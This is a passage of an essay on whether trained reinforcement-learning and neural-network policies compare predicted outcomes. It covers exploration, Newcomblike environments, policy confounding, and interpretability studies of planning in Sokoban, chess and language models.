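Suppose *Q*(5) is 5 and *Q*(10) is 0. Without exploration, the agent takes the 5 and receives a reward of 5, which leaves *Q*(5) unchanged. *Q*(10) can change only if the agent takes the 10, so the agent takes the 5 every time. Learning can produce values close to these. If both estimates start at 0, the step size is 0.5 and the agent happens to take the 5 first, *Q*(5) rises to 2.5, then 3.75, and continues towards 5, while *Q*(10) stays at 0.

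Exploration corrects the error. With the same step size, taking the 10 once raises *Q*(10) from 0 to 5, and taking it again raises it to 7.5. If the agent breaks the tie at 5 in favour of the 5-dollar bill, it has to take the 10 twice before it prefers it. An agent that picks a bill at random on 10% of steps takes the 10 on 5% of them, so two trials take 40 steps on average. About 4% of such agents would need more than 100 steps.

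Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, work out when a learner that never explores gets stuck. It can get stuck because of a decoy, a hypothesis that correctly predicts the payoff of the action it recommends, even though another action pays more. Here the decoy is "the 5 pays 5 and the 10 pays 0". If the learner's hypotheses include a decoy, it has some chance of repeating the decoy action forever. If they don't, it learns successfully from any starting data. An agent that knew the two bills add up to 15 would not need to explore, because receiving 5 from one would show that the other pays 10. The paper finds that decoys are common in most of the problem types it examines.

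### What the Q-learner shares with the proof searcher

The decoy assigns the bills the same payoffs as the spurious sentence that the proof-searching agent proves by Löb's theorem. Both agents compare 5 with 0 and take the 5. Because they never take the 10, they never find out that its payoff isn't 0.

However, the proof-searching agent reaches its verdict by reasoning about its own choice, while the Q-learner's 0 is a starting value or the result of an unlucky early sample. The Q-learner's choice only prevents that value from being corrected. Making the Q-learner take the 10 twice would correct it by supplying the missing data, whereas the proof-searching agent already has all the facts about the payoffs.

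This cure works because an agent that learns from its own actions can observe their effects without distortion. Schulte and Poupart (2024) argue in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* that such an agent has access to whatever influenced its actions, so no hidden common cause can link an action to its reward. The average reward that follows an action is then the reward the action causes.

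Training on someone else's records offers no such assurance. In Schulte and Poupart's sports example, a player shoots only when healthy and close to the goal, and half of those shots go in. A coach whose data leave out the player's health would estimate that a shot near the goal has a 1/2 chance of scoring. But if the coach orders a shot from there without knowing whether the player is healthy, the chance is only 1/4.

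The same distinction applies to Demski and Garrabrant's cosmic-ray example. A network could learn to avoid the right-hand path from records in which only damaged machines went right. It is much less likely to learn this from its own exploration, because a healthy agent exploring at random will sometimes go right and see what is there.

### Values that assume the agent's later behaviour

In a task with several steps, the value of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards. The standard definition makes this explicit:

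$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,Q^{\pi}(s',a')$$

Here *s* is the current situation, *R* is the immediate reward, *P* gives the probability of each next situation *s′*, and γ discounts later rewards. The policy π inside the sum gives the probability of each later action *a′*, so every option is scored on the assumption that the agent will follow its own policy afterward.

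Suppose an agent first chooses between a sure 6 dollars and a door that leads to the choice between the 5 and the 10. If it habitually takes the 5, the door is worth 5 and the agent takes the 6. That value is accurate, but it is below 6 only because the agent would take the 5 once inside.

The error also takes longer to correct. If the agent explores at random 10% of the time at each choice, it goes through the door in 5% of episodes and takes the 10 in 5% of those, or once every 400 episodes. The two trials that correct *Q*(10) now take 800 episodes on average. The agent must then go through the door once more, which takes another 20 on average, before the door's value rises from 5 to 6.25 and exceeds the sure 6.

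This is a problem for the sceptic, because a value network contains a prediction of its own later behaviour. The prediction is amortized, meaning that training has folded it into a single number and the agent doesn't simulate its later choice when it acts. But the definition fixes the present action *a* and uses the policy only from the next step onwards. So the score for taking the 10 doesn't depend on whether the agent is about to take it, as long as the environment responds only to what the agent actually does.

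### When the environment reacts to the policy

Some environments respond to an agent's general tendencies as well. If other drivers know that a type of self-driving car is usually timid, they may cut it off more often, even on a day when it drives aggressively. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, call this a Newcomblike decision process, in which rewards and transitions depend on the situation, the action and the agent's policy.

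The name comes from Newcomb's problem, in which an agent may take only an opaque box or both that box and a transparent one containing a smaller prize. A predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, depending on what it expects the agent to do. In Bell and colleagues' version, the agent takes only the opaque box with probability *q*, and the box is full with the same probability.

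| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | 10 | 0 |
| Take both boxes | 15 | 5 |

Taking one box yields 10*q* on average and taking both yields 5 + 10*q*, so for any fixed policy both boxes are better by 5. But the policy as a whole earns

$$q\cdot 10q+(1-q)(5+10q)=5+5q$$

This is the same expression as in the five-and-ten problem. An agent that always takes one box gets 10, while one that always takes both gets 5.

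A policy is *ratifiable* if every action it takes with positive probability has the highest expected reward given that the agent follows that policy. The term comes from a doctrine in philosophical decision theory that a decision is rational only if the chosen act looks best once the agent has decided. Bell and colleagues prove that a value-based learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy if its value estimates become accurate and it comes to choose the action with the highest estimate.

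If the agent has settled on taking only the opaque box, that box is almost always full, so whenever the agent explores by taking both boxes, it gets 15 instead of 10. Its estimates come to reflect this, and it switches to taking both. The opaque box is then almost always empty, so when the agent explores by taking it alone, it gets 0 instead of 5, and it goes back to taking both. It ends up with 5, even though a policy of taking only the opaque box would earn 10.

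Its final estimates are 5 and 0, the same as the stuck Q-learner's, but exploration now supports them. The 0 is accurate for a single exploratory choice by an agent that normally takes both boxes, but wrong for what an agent with a policy of taking one box would earn. MIRI's example of the would-be security guard shows the same difference. Causal decision theorists think taking both boxes is right, so they wouldn't count this outcome as a mistake.

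Bell and colleagues leave policy-gradient methods for later work, but the standard update rule has the same problem. It changes the score for taking one box by an average of

$$q(1-q)\left[10q-(5+10q)\right]=-5q(1-q)$$

while the true slope of the expected payoff is +5*q*(1−*q*). The rule pushes the policy in exactly the wrong direction because it ignores the effect of the policy on the payoffs.

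Ratifiability also shows why exploration matters. If the agent doesn't keep trying every action, Bell and colleagues can prove only that the actions it still takes have equal value. Every deterministic policy meets that condition, including always taking the 5 in the ordinary five-and-ten problem. If the agent never stops exploring, that policy is ruled out because the 10 pays more whatever the agent usually does.

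Even endless exploration can leave an agent with the worse of two ratifiable policies. One example is a coordination game in which the opponent draws its moves from the agent's own policy. Each player gets 2 if both play *a*, 1 if both play *b*, and nothing if they differ. If the agent always plays *b*, an exploratory *a* earns 0 because the opponent plays *b*. More generally, *b* pays more on average whenever the agent plays *a* less than a third of the time, so the agent learns to prefer *b*. The result resembles that of Garrabrant's twins, who both take the 5, but here the agent's policy affects which action it learns to prefer through the opponent's moves rather than through a proof.

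Other learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, an agent chooses between two cities, and Death predicts the agent's policy. The agent gets 10 if it avoids Death and 0 otherwise. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An agent that favours the action with the highest estimated value never does this, so its policy cannot converge.

A separate literature draws a similar distinction. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls a policy stable if it is optimal in the environment it creates, and optimal if it earns the most once we count its effect on the environment. A stable policy can earn less than an optimal one. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, shows that a learner mixing several policies can always approach a local form of stability, in which small changes bring no gain, but may never reach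 the full form. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) aims for the optimal policy instead.

An agent can reach the better outcome by scoring whole policies. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that calculates the expected reward of each policy on a list and follows the best. In a version of Newcomb's problem with payoffs of 10, 0, 11 and 1, it takes one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 55%. But the agent starts with the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it succeeds in this task by direct optimization, without learning anything.

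Bell and colleagues' learners don't represent their own policies. The predictor or opponent has the information about the agent, and that information reaches the agent only through its rewards. The present choice therefore still doesn't meet condition 3, even though its probability affects the values.

### Habits that hold only on the usual path

A network can also come to rely on regularities in its own behaviour. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) demonstrate this with a small maze in *Bad Habits*. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and must walk to the goal of the same colour, earning +1 for the right goal and −1 for the wrong one. It can do this by remembering the signal, but once it always goes up after green and down after purple, it can infer the right goal from its position instead.

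Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a policy-gradient method that learns from its latest experience, then tested them in a maze with an icy patch that pushed them from one path to the other. Average performance in the icy maze improved early in training, then fell as the agents committed to their usual routes. After slipping, the agents could no longer reliably choose the correct goal.

They call the cause policy confounding, in which an agent's own policy creates a correlation that the network comes to rely on. Under the usual policy, arriving at the green goal always brings +1, because the agent goes there only after a green signal. If something else puts the agent there, the reward may be +1 or −1. In another test, agents had to fetch a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other. They learned to treat being near the door as a sign that they had the key, and failed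 when they started near the door without the key.

More varied experience often helps. DQN, a form of Q-learning that trains on stored experience, handled the ice when it kept its last 100,000 steps but not when it kept only 10,000. With the smaller memory, it succeeded if it continued to explore on 10% of steps. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones also worked in the maze, but not in the key task. Suau and colleagues leave open how often the problem occurs in realistic settings, though they cite earlier studies in which agents relied on timers, body postures or their own previous actions.

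These habits come closer to a spurious counterfactual than the Q-learner's false 0 does, because the agent's own behaviour helps to produce the error. The network in effect uses its position on the upper path as evidence that the signal was green, which works only because the agent normally takes that path when the signal is green. The agent also avoids the cases that would expose the error by keeping to its usual route. But the regularity concerns choices the agent has already made, and the experiments don't show that the network predicts the outcomes of its options.

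### Where the comparison takes place

The two simplest learners differ on the four conditions:

| Condition | Policy-gradient agent with two scores | Q-learning agent |
|---|---|---|
| Options represented | Yes, with a probability for each | Yes, with a value for each |
| Outcome predicted for each | No | Yes |
| Self-prediction used in the predictions | No | Later choices only, and only in tasks with several steps |
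| Choice made by comparing predicted outcomes | No | Yes |

The Q-learner meets conditions 1, 2 and 4, so the sceptic's second premise is false as a general claim about trained policies. The line of code that picks the highest value is part of the policy, which could not act without it, even though a sceptic could reply that it is separate from the network, which only produces the values. The sceptic's conclusion still holds in this case, but for the narrower reason that the values contain no prediction of the present choice.

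For the policy-gradient agent, the comparison happens during training. It is between payoffs the agent actually received on different occasions, so it needs no counterfactuals, and the finished policy contains only the result. The Q-learner learns its predictions during training but still compares them every time it acts.

The policy-gradient agent has only two scores, so it has nowhere to store a predicted payoff. But a large policy network trained by the same rule has many hidden layers, and nothing in the rule prevents them from learning to predict the outcomes of several actions if that earns more reward.

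## A Sokoban network that forms plans without being built to plan

A policy network rewarded only for playing Sokoban well has learned to plan routes and act on them. In Sokoban, a player walks around a small grid and must push four boxes onto four target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. A move that looks good can therefore make the level unsolvable many steps later, which is why researchers often use the game to test planning.

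*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network, which is called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Later researchers mostly study a version with three recurrent layers, meaning layers with a memory. Each layer's memory has the same layout as the board, with 32 numbers for every square. Before each move, the network runs through its three layers three times. Each run is called a tick, and the memory carries over from tick to tick and from move to move.

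The designers gave the network no world model, a component that predicts how the board will change. It learned by a policy-gradient method, earning a reward of 10 for solving a level and 1 for each box pushed onto a target, and losing 1 for each box pushed off a target and a small amount for every step. It outputs a probability for each action and a single estimate of future reward from the current position. Neither output predicts the future reward from each action, so if the network compares outcomes like a Q-learner, it must do so internally.

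Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour alone. Their agent solved 99% of unseen levels. On a harder set, it solved about 5% more levels when they made it stand still for a few steps before its first move. They conclude that it computes its plan "dynamically, amortised over many steps". Here "amortised" means that the work is spread over the moves of one game, whereas Millidge uses the word for work finished in training. They also ask whether a network that had learned to imitate a planning program almost perfectly should count as planning. Behaviour can't settle that question for the sceptic, whose premise is about what happens inside the network.

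### Reading the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside a DRC agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They say that an agent plans if it:

1. forms plans, which are sequences of possible future actions;
2. evaluates those plans by predicting their consequences;
3. is influenced by the plans when it acts.

They trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The possible labels are up, down, left, right and "never", which means not again in this game. The correct labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label a position only after the agent had finished playing.

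Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the second-layer probes scored about 0.93 for box pushes and 0.86 for the agent's steps, averaged over the five answers. Probes given only the square's contents scored about 0.25 and 0.23. Bush and colleagues had much less success decoding the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. The network seems to store its plan as directions tied to squares rather than as a list of moves.

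The arrows spread forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. In one hand-built level, the early plan took a box down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the agent's way to another box. Within a few ticks, the plan switched to a longer route. In other levels, the plan at first took two boxes to the same target, then redirected one of them. Bush and colleagues take these cases as signs that the agent evaluates its plans. But these are selected examples, and a network could revise a route this way without scoring the alternatives. When the researchers removed a wall mid-game to open a shortcut, the plan changed in some levels but not in others.

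The plans also improve when the agent has more time before it acts. In 1,000 games, Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and the decoded plan came to predict the agent's later moves more accurately. They also built levels in which the obvious first push seals off a corridor with another box at its far end. The agent solved at least half of these levels with no extra time when the corridor was 2 squares long, but needed three extra steps to do so when it was 14 squares long. We would expect this if the plan has to grow back from the far end before it can affect the first move.

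A trained agent can give itself extra time to compute. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that their agent sometimes walks in a loop before it touches a box. The decoded plan improves 60% faster per step during these loops than at other times, and making the agent wait six steps at the start of a level removed about three quarters of the early loops. The agent would gain nothing by waiting if it had already learned the answer for every position during training.

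### Steering the agent onto the longer route

Bush and colleagues also changed the agent's plan to see whether its behaviour would change too. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route.

To steer the agent, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's memory at squares along the short route at every step. They also added an arrow at the start of the long route until the agent had made that first move. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a baseline, they added random patterns of similar size.

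| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe pattern | Agent's route: random pattern | Box's route: probe pattern | Box's route: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

For the agent's route, the random patterns' success rates had a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points, so some arbitrary disturbances diverted the agent quite often. The probe patterns still succeeded far more often, except perhaps for box routes in the first layer. In the examples shown, the decoded plans also switched to the long route, which suggests that the agent was following a different plan and not merely being disrupted.

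The long route was meaningfully worse by the standard the agent had learned. Each extra step reduced the reward by only 0.01, but training also discounted future rewards by 3% per step, so a reward that came ten steps later lost about a quarter of its value.

Steering can also help the agent. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels that the agent always failed without extra time, because its first push sealed a corridor. In one version, they implanted a single arrow that marked the corridor entrance as a square the agent would step onto. This worked very well in the second layer. The representation of a later move changed the agent's current move, so it pushed the box out of the way and went on to solve the level.

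### How the network builds and prunes its routes

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced the plan to individual parts of the network. The three layers have 96 channels between them, each storing one number per square. The researchers inspected them all and identified 59 *path channels* that hold planned moves. For example, a high value at a square in a "box down" channel means that a box on that square will go down. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover moves up to about 50 steps ahead, so the network can store two pushes that start from the same square at different times.

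The researchers then erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, so the network had to refill them from the current board. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. Doing this to 37 randomly chosen path channels still caused a drop of 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels explains only part of the difference.

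The network extends its plan using *kernels*, small grids of weights that update each square based on its neighbours. Some kernels extend a route forwards from a box, one square at a time, and others extend it backwards from a target. In effect, they encode where a box will be after a push, so the network has learned part of a world model.

Walls and other obstacles produce negative values in the path channels. The same kernels pass these values back along the route, which weakens it until another route can replace it. To test this, the researchers forced the negative values at a wall to be positive, and the network then planned a route through the wall. In cases of apparent pruning from 512 levels, the same change prevented the pruning in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones.

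Another mechanism chooses between routes that leave a square in different directions. Each direction strengthens itself and suppresses the others, so a small lead quickly grows until one direction wins. In a level with two equally good routes, one won within a couple of steps. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. They found path channels, extension kernels and this competition in four more networks they had trained from different random starting points.

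Taufeeque and colleagues compare the values in the path channels to those of a Q-learner, because the path-channel values spread from targets and obstacles and the higher value wins. But these values don't track the reward a route would bring. In one test, the researchers preloaded the network with a route of 13 squares and a route of 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route because that route's signal was stronger when it reached the target. Shorter routes normally win only because they connect sooner.

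The two Taufeeque papers, which share several authors, differ in emphasis. The 2024 paper reports a failed attempt to find a separate value for each plan, and suggests with low confidence that the network doesn't generate several plans, evaluate them and pick the best. The 2025 paper presents the network as a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that has learned to pursue a goal through internal reasoning. The evidence supports a position between these two, in which the network does choose between competing routes, but based on how strongly each one connects, which usually matches how much reward it brings.

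### An implanted prediction that comes true

When a probe decodes "never" at a square, it is decoding a prediction about the agent's own behaviour. Bush and colleagues implanted this prediction along a route the agent would otherwise have taken. The agent then avoided that route, which made the prediction true and left the agent with the worse option. The proof-searching agent's reasoning about its own actions is self-fulfilling in a similar way.

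How close the similarity is depends on whether the marks are beliefs or intentions. If they are beliefs, the network forecasts its own behaviour and acts on the forecast. If they are intentions, they predict behaviour only because they control it, as a delivery driver's route sheet predicts where the van will go. Crossing a street off the sheet changes the route, but doesn't give the driver a false belief about the street.

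One of Bush and colleagues' experiments favours intention. They ran the network on levels with no agent, where no box would ever move. An accurate forecast would have been "never" on every square, but the network still represented routes from boxes to targets. This is weak evidence, since the network was not trained on such levels and the routes later disappeared in some of them. Still, it suggests that the arrows represent a way to solve the level more than a forecast of what will happen.

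On either reading, the experiment lacks a central part of the five-and-ten failure, a false belief about the rejected option. Nobody has shown that the steered network held a false belief about the reward for taking the short route. The implanted marks may have removed that route from the options the network evaluated.

The marks could also act like walls. Taufeeque and colleagues found that obstacles lower the values in the path channels, and the earlier probes draw on those same channels, so adding the pattern for "never" may have a similar effect. If so, the network would be treating a place it won't go as a place it can't go, and its own choice would have distorted how it represents the option it rejected. That would be much closer to a spurious counterfactual. Researchers could test this by checking whether an implanted "never" sends the same negative signal back along the route as a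 real wall does.

The implanted prediction also depended on continued intervention. Bush and colleagues renewed the "never" marks at every step. In the 2024 experiments, when Taufeeque and colleagues stopped steering their agent towards a worse plan, it usually formed a better one and followed it. Their steering also tended to fail when the intended move would have left a box stuck, so information about consequences could override an implanted plan, a protection the proof-searching agent lacks.

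The competition between routes does contain a loop that runs without an experimenter's intervention. A direction that leads at one tick strengthens itself for the next, so the network's provisional choice helps produce its final one. In the preloaded level, this loop settled on the longer route, although there too the researchers had supplied the starting position.

### What this means for the sceptic

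The Sokoban network meets condition 1, because it can hold two routes for the same box at once. It only partly meets condition 2. Its kernels predict where a push will take a box, and its path channels register whether a route reaches a target or runs into a wall, but no one has found a predicted reward for each route.

The corridor experiment is good evidence of condition 3 for later actions, since implanting a later step changed the agent's first push. Condition 3 is harder to judge for the present choice. The plan includes the next move, and each tick starts from the plan left by the previous one, so information about the choice in progress does feed into that choice. But it remains unproven that this information changes the predicted outcome of the option the network rejects.

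The network also meets condition 4 if we count comparing signal strengths as comparing predicted outcomes. The comparison does affect behaviour. Taufeeque and colleagues made the agent take a different action in 86.3% of cases by editing the box-movement channels.

The Sokoban agent is a harder case for the sceptic than the Q-learner, which compares its options in a line of code outside the network. In the Sokoban agent, routes compete inside the network, through a process no programmer wrote. It is hard to claim that a trained policy never compares its options, though a sceptic can still say that this one doesn't compare the payoffs of those options.

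The DRC results leave Millidge's doubt about networks without recurrence largely unresolved, because the DRC has a memory and runs its layers repeatedly. Bush and colleagues found preliminary signs of planning in a Sokoban network that has neither feature, but the stronger evidence on look-ahead in such networks comes from work on chess and language.

The evidence also comes from small networks and mostly from one game. The 2024 network has about 1.3 million parameters. Its memory is laid out like the board, which suits a game in which everything happens between neighbouring squares. In a version of Pac-Man, Bush and colleagues found little sign of the agent-movement map that had worked in Sokoban. They had more success with a map of the next 16 steps, but describe these results as very preliminary. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that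 an agent with a different architecture, a transformer, can also learn to search trees when its only reward comes at the end.

Even the 2025 account of the Sokoban network doesn't explain how the network switches between boxes, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes which plan the network chooses, in ways that don't match which plan is best. Those choices would be a good place to look for a self-fulfilling prediction that no experimenter had implanted.

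## Chess and language networks that represent their own later outputs

The Sokoban network has a memory and runs its layers several times before each move. Most large language models and many recent chess networks are transformers, which pass each input through a fixed stack of layers once. Millidge doubted that such a network could search. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) quotes a blunter version of the objection from Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, who argue that a system that spends the same time on every word "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own".

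### How layers can stand in for steps

A programmer can replace a loop that runs ten times with ten consecutive copies of its contents. A network can do much the same, because each layer works on the results of the layer before. One layer might compute where a knight could land, and a later layer might compute what the knight would attack from there.

A network's depth limits how long such a chain can be. If every step takes at least one layer, a 15-layer network can't take 16 steps that each depend on the one before. Each layer can do many things in parallel, but its size limits how many. The network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, stores 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 49,152 in total. With about 30 legal moves per turn, there are about 27,000 possible sequences of three moves, which leaves fewer than two numbers for each. The network couldn't hold all the resulting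 boards separately, so any search inside it has to be selective as well as short.

The fixed-depth objection therefore rules out a search that continues until it finds an answer, but not one that looks a few moves ahead. Only experiments can show whether training produces this shorter search.

### A chess network that looks ahead in one pass

Leela normally combines its policy network with a tree search program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the policy network alone, which gives every legal move a probability after a single pass. It has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and a slightly smaller relative is rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. The network Jenner and colleagues studied learned to imitate the results of tree searches that used an earlier network, which is a straightforward case of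 amortized optimization.

Many chess positions don't require look-ahead, so the researchers selected positions where it was likely to matter. They began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best line of play. They counted each side's moves separately, so the "third move" is the player's second. They kept a puzzle only if:

- a much weaker network, with 390,000 parameters, gave each of the player's moves in the line a probability of no more than 10%;
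- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%;
- the weaker network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was close to forced.

About 22,500 puzzles remained. This selection favours sacrifices. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, compared with 47% in the original set. The evidence for look-ahead is weaker in the remaining 17%.

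In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and a rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its decision to move the knight. Jenner and colleagues tested this by *activation patching*, which copies part of a network's activity from one run into another. They altered the board slightly so that the winning move no longer worked, and chose alterations that barely affected the weaker network. They copied the activations for one square from a run on the altered board into a run on the original board.

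In the middle layers, the square where the third move lands was unusually important. Patching it at layer 10 reduced the log odds of the right move by 1.88 on average, equivalent to a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square of the first move, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

This information often reaches the first move's square from the third move's through one attention head in layer 12. An attention head is a component that carries information between squares. Cutting that connection, one of about 1.5 million in the network, reduced the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Cutting the other 4,095 connections in the same head had much less effect. Other heads link squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between, and seem to compute what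 a piece could do after its next move. Blocking the relevant heads at the third move's square reduced the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles.

A probe identified the landing square of the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

A network trained purely by imitation had therefore learned to use later moves to choose the current one. But Jenner and colleagues examined one line of play at a time and did not test whether Leela compares several lines.

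### Longer lines and rival moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves, the player's third and fourth. The probes were less accurate for later moves, and for the seventh they did only slightly better than on a random network. Patching the seventh move's square had a small effect, so Cruz thinks the seventh move is close to the limit of the network's look-ahead. The network's depth may explain this limit, but learning longer lines may also have brought little benefit.

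The mechanism depends heavily on the type of position. The layer-12 head matters most when the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed and the player then moves somewhere else. If all three moves land on the same square, two other heads matter more, and if they land on three different squares, no single head has much effect. The layer-12 head also matters more when the line ends in checkmate. But it responds to similar patterns whether they occur in moves one to three, three to five or five to seven, which suggests a reusable mechanism rather than a separate rule for each distance.

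Cruz then looked for positions in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30% and the rest of both lines was fairly certain. Together with other requirements, such as different landing squares for the moves under study, this left about 600 of roughly 4 million puzzles. Patching the square of the second line's first move made Leela favour the first line, and patching the square of the second line's third move often did so too. The network can therefore represent later moves from two lines at once, and both can affect its choice.

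This does not show that the network scores the two lines against each other. The probabilities of all the moves must add up to 1, so anything that lowers one move's probability raises the others. Two independent pattern detectors, each supporting its own move, could produce the same result. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

### A winning move that the network finds but does not play

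Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the network finally chose a different one. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, using criteria close to those of Jenner and colleagues. The look-ahead still seemed to work in these puzzles. The connection in the layer-12 head still mattered, and a probe read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

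Play also improves with depth in the layer-by-layer readings. In a tournament between the layers, the network was rated 609 after the first layer, 993 after the sixth, 1,082 after the eleventh and 2,268 after the fifteenth. In one puzzle, it favoured captures in the early layers, then a check, then a quiet rook move, and finally the winning knight sacrifice. This looks more like a series of improving rules of thumb than a systematic search through a tree of moves.

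A learned preference for safety seems to override the right answer in the forgotten puzzles. About 87% of these puzzles involve a sacrifice, and the network's late layers increasingly favour safe moves. When the researchers steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. The same kind of steering raised the share solved in a general set of puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%.

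Leela's network has a second output, a value head, which estimates who will win from a position. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, it rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after the move the network chose. An agent that chose between the two moves by this comparison would have played the winning one. But each estimate requires a separate pass on a board that the network doesn't receive when it chooses its move. The network's ability to evaluate both outcomes therefore doesn't show that it chooses by comparing them.

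The network's mistake resembles that of the chess player in the Troll Bridge discussion, who rejects a move because it looks insane without working out where it leads. However, the network's value head usually evaluates the rejected move correctly. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that the preference for safety makes sense in the games the network trained on and carries over to positions where it doesn't. Nothing in their results indicates that the network avoids the sacrifice because it predicts that it won't play it, so the bad choice appears not to involve a spurious counterfactual.

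### Choosing "an" because of "accountant"

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Probes can sometimes read a later token from its activations, but Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that this isn't enough to show planning. We can predict what comes next from a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6, but the program needs no plan. They say that a model engages in *latent planning* if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that does two things:

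1. It causes the model to produce that word or concept later on (*forward planning*).
2. It causes the model to first produce words that prepare for it (*backward planning*).

When a language model writes "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of Austin may form at the word "Texas" and cause the model to write "Austin" later. But that representation probably doesn't cause the model to write "is", which would follow anyway, so this isn't backward planning.

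The prompt "Someone who handles financial records is" makes a better test. The natural continuation is "an accountant", and to choose "an" over "a", the model needs some information about the noun that follows. Hanna and Ameisen tested five models from the open Qwen-3 family, ranging from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. The 0.6B and 1.7B models always wrote "a". The 4B and 8B models did better, and the 14B model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right.

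The researchers used transcoders, auxiliary networks that break a layer's computation into interpretable features. In the 14B model, a feature for "accountant" was active before the article and made "an" more likely, partly by activating other features that promote articles. Switching off such planning features made the models less likely to write "an" where they had correctly done so. Multiplying the features by five greatly improved performance on the "an" cases the models had got wrong. This amplification also worked in the 4B and 8B models, so they have at least the beginnings of the mechanism.

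Another task began "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". Models with fewer than 14B parameters could work out that one dog remained, but they failed to use that number when choosing the verb before it, and produced phrases like "there are 1 dog".

### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming verse tests planning over a longer distance. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before the model began the second line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. The model normally wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", changing the middle of the line to suit the new ending.

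Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning when they gave the Qwen-3 models 985 opening lines. The 14B model produced a true rhyme about 60% of the time, but it usually began the second line with little planning and retrieved the sound it needed from the first line near the end. Steering the rhyme features made the larger models produce the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, which is evidence of forward planning. But the words they wrote before the new rhyme made it no more likely than the words they wrote without steering did. Even the 14B model rarely planned several tokens ahead, although it sometimes seemed to prepare short phrases such as "in the night".

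They suggest that ordinary training puts little pressure on a model to plan. The model learns to predict the next token of existing text, so even if it would have written "a" before "accountant", the text supplies the correct "an". A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own output must continue from the words it has already written, and so may face more pressure to plan. Their experiments don't test this idea, but if it is right, results from text prediction could understate how much reward-trained policies plan.

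Maar and colleagues report planning in all 23 open models they tested, from 1B to 32B parameters. They calculated the average difference between a model's activations on lines with two different rhymes, then added that difference at the end of a new line. This changed the rhyme of the next line the model wrote, and often the words leading up to it. For example, one model's line changed from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". They then removed the first line and the final rhyming word and had the model complete the rest. The model produced a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the middle of the line must have been preparing for that rhyme to some extent.

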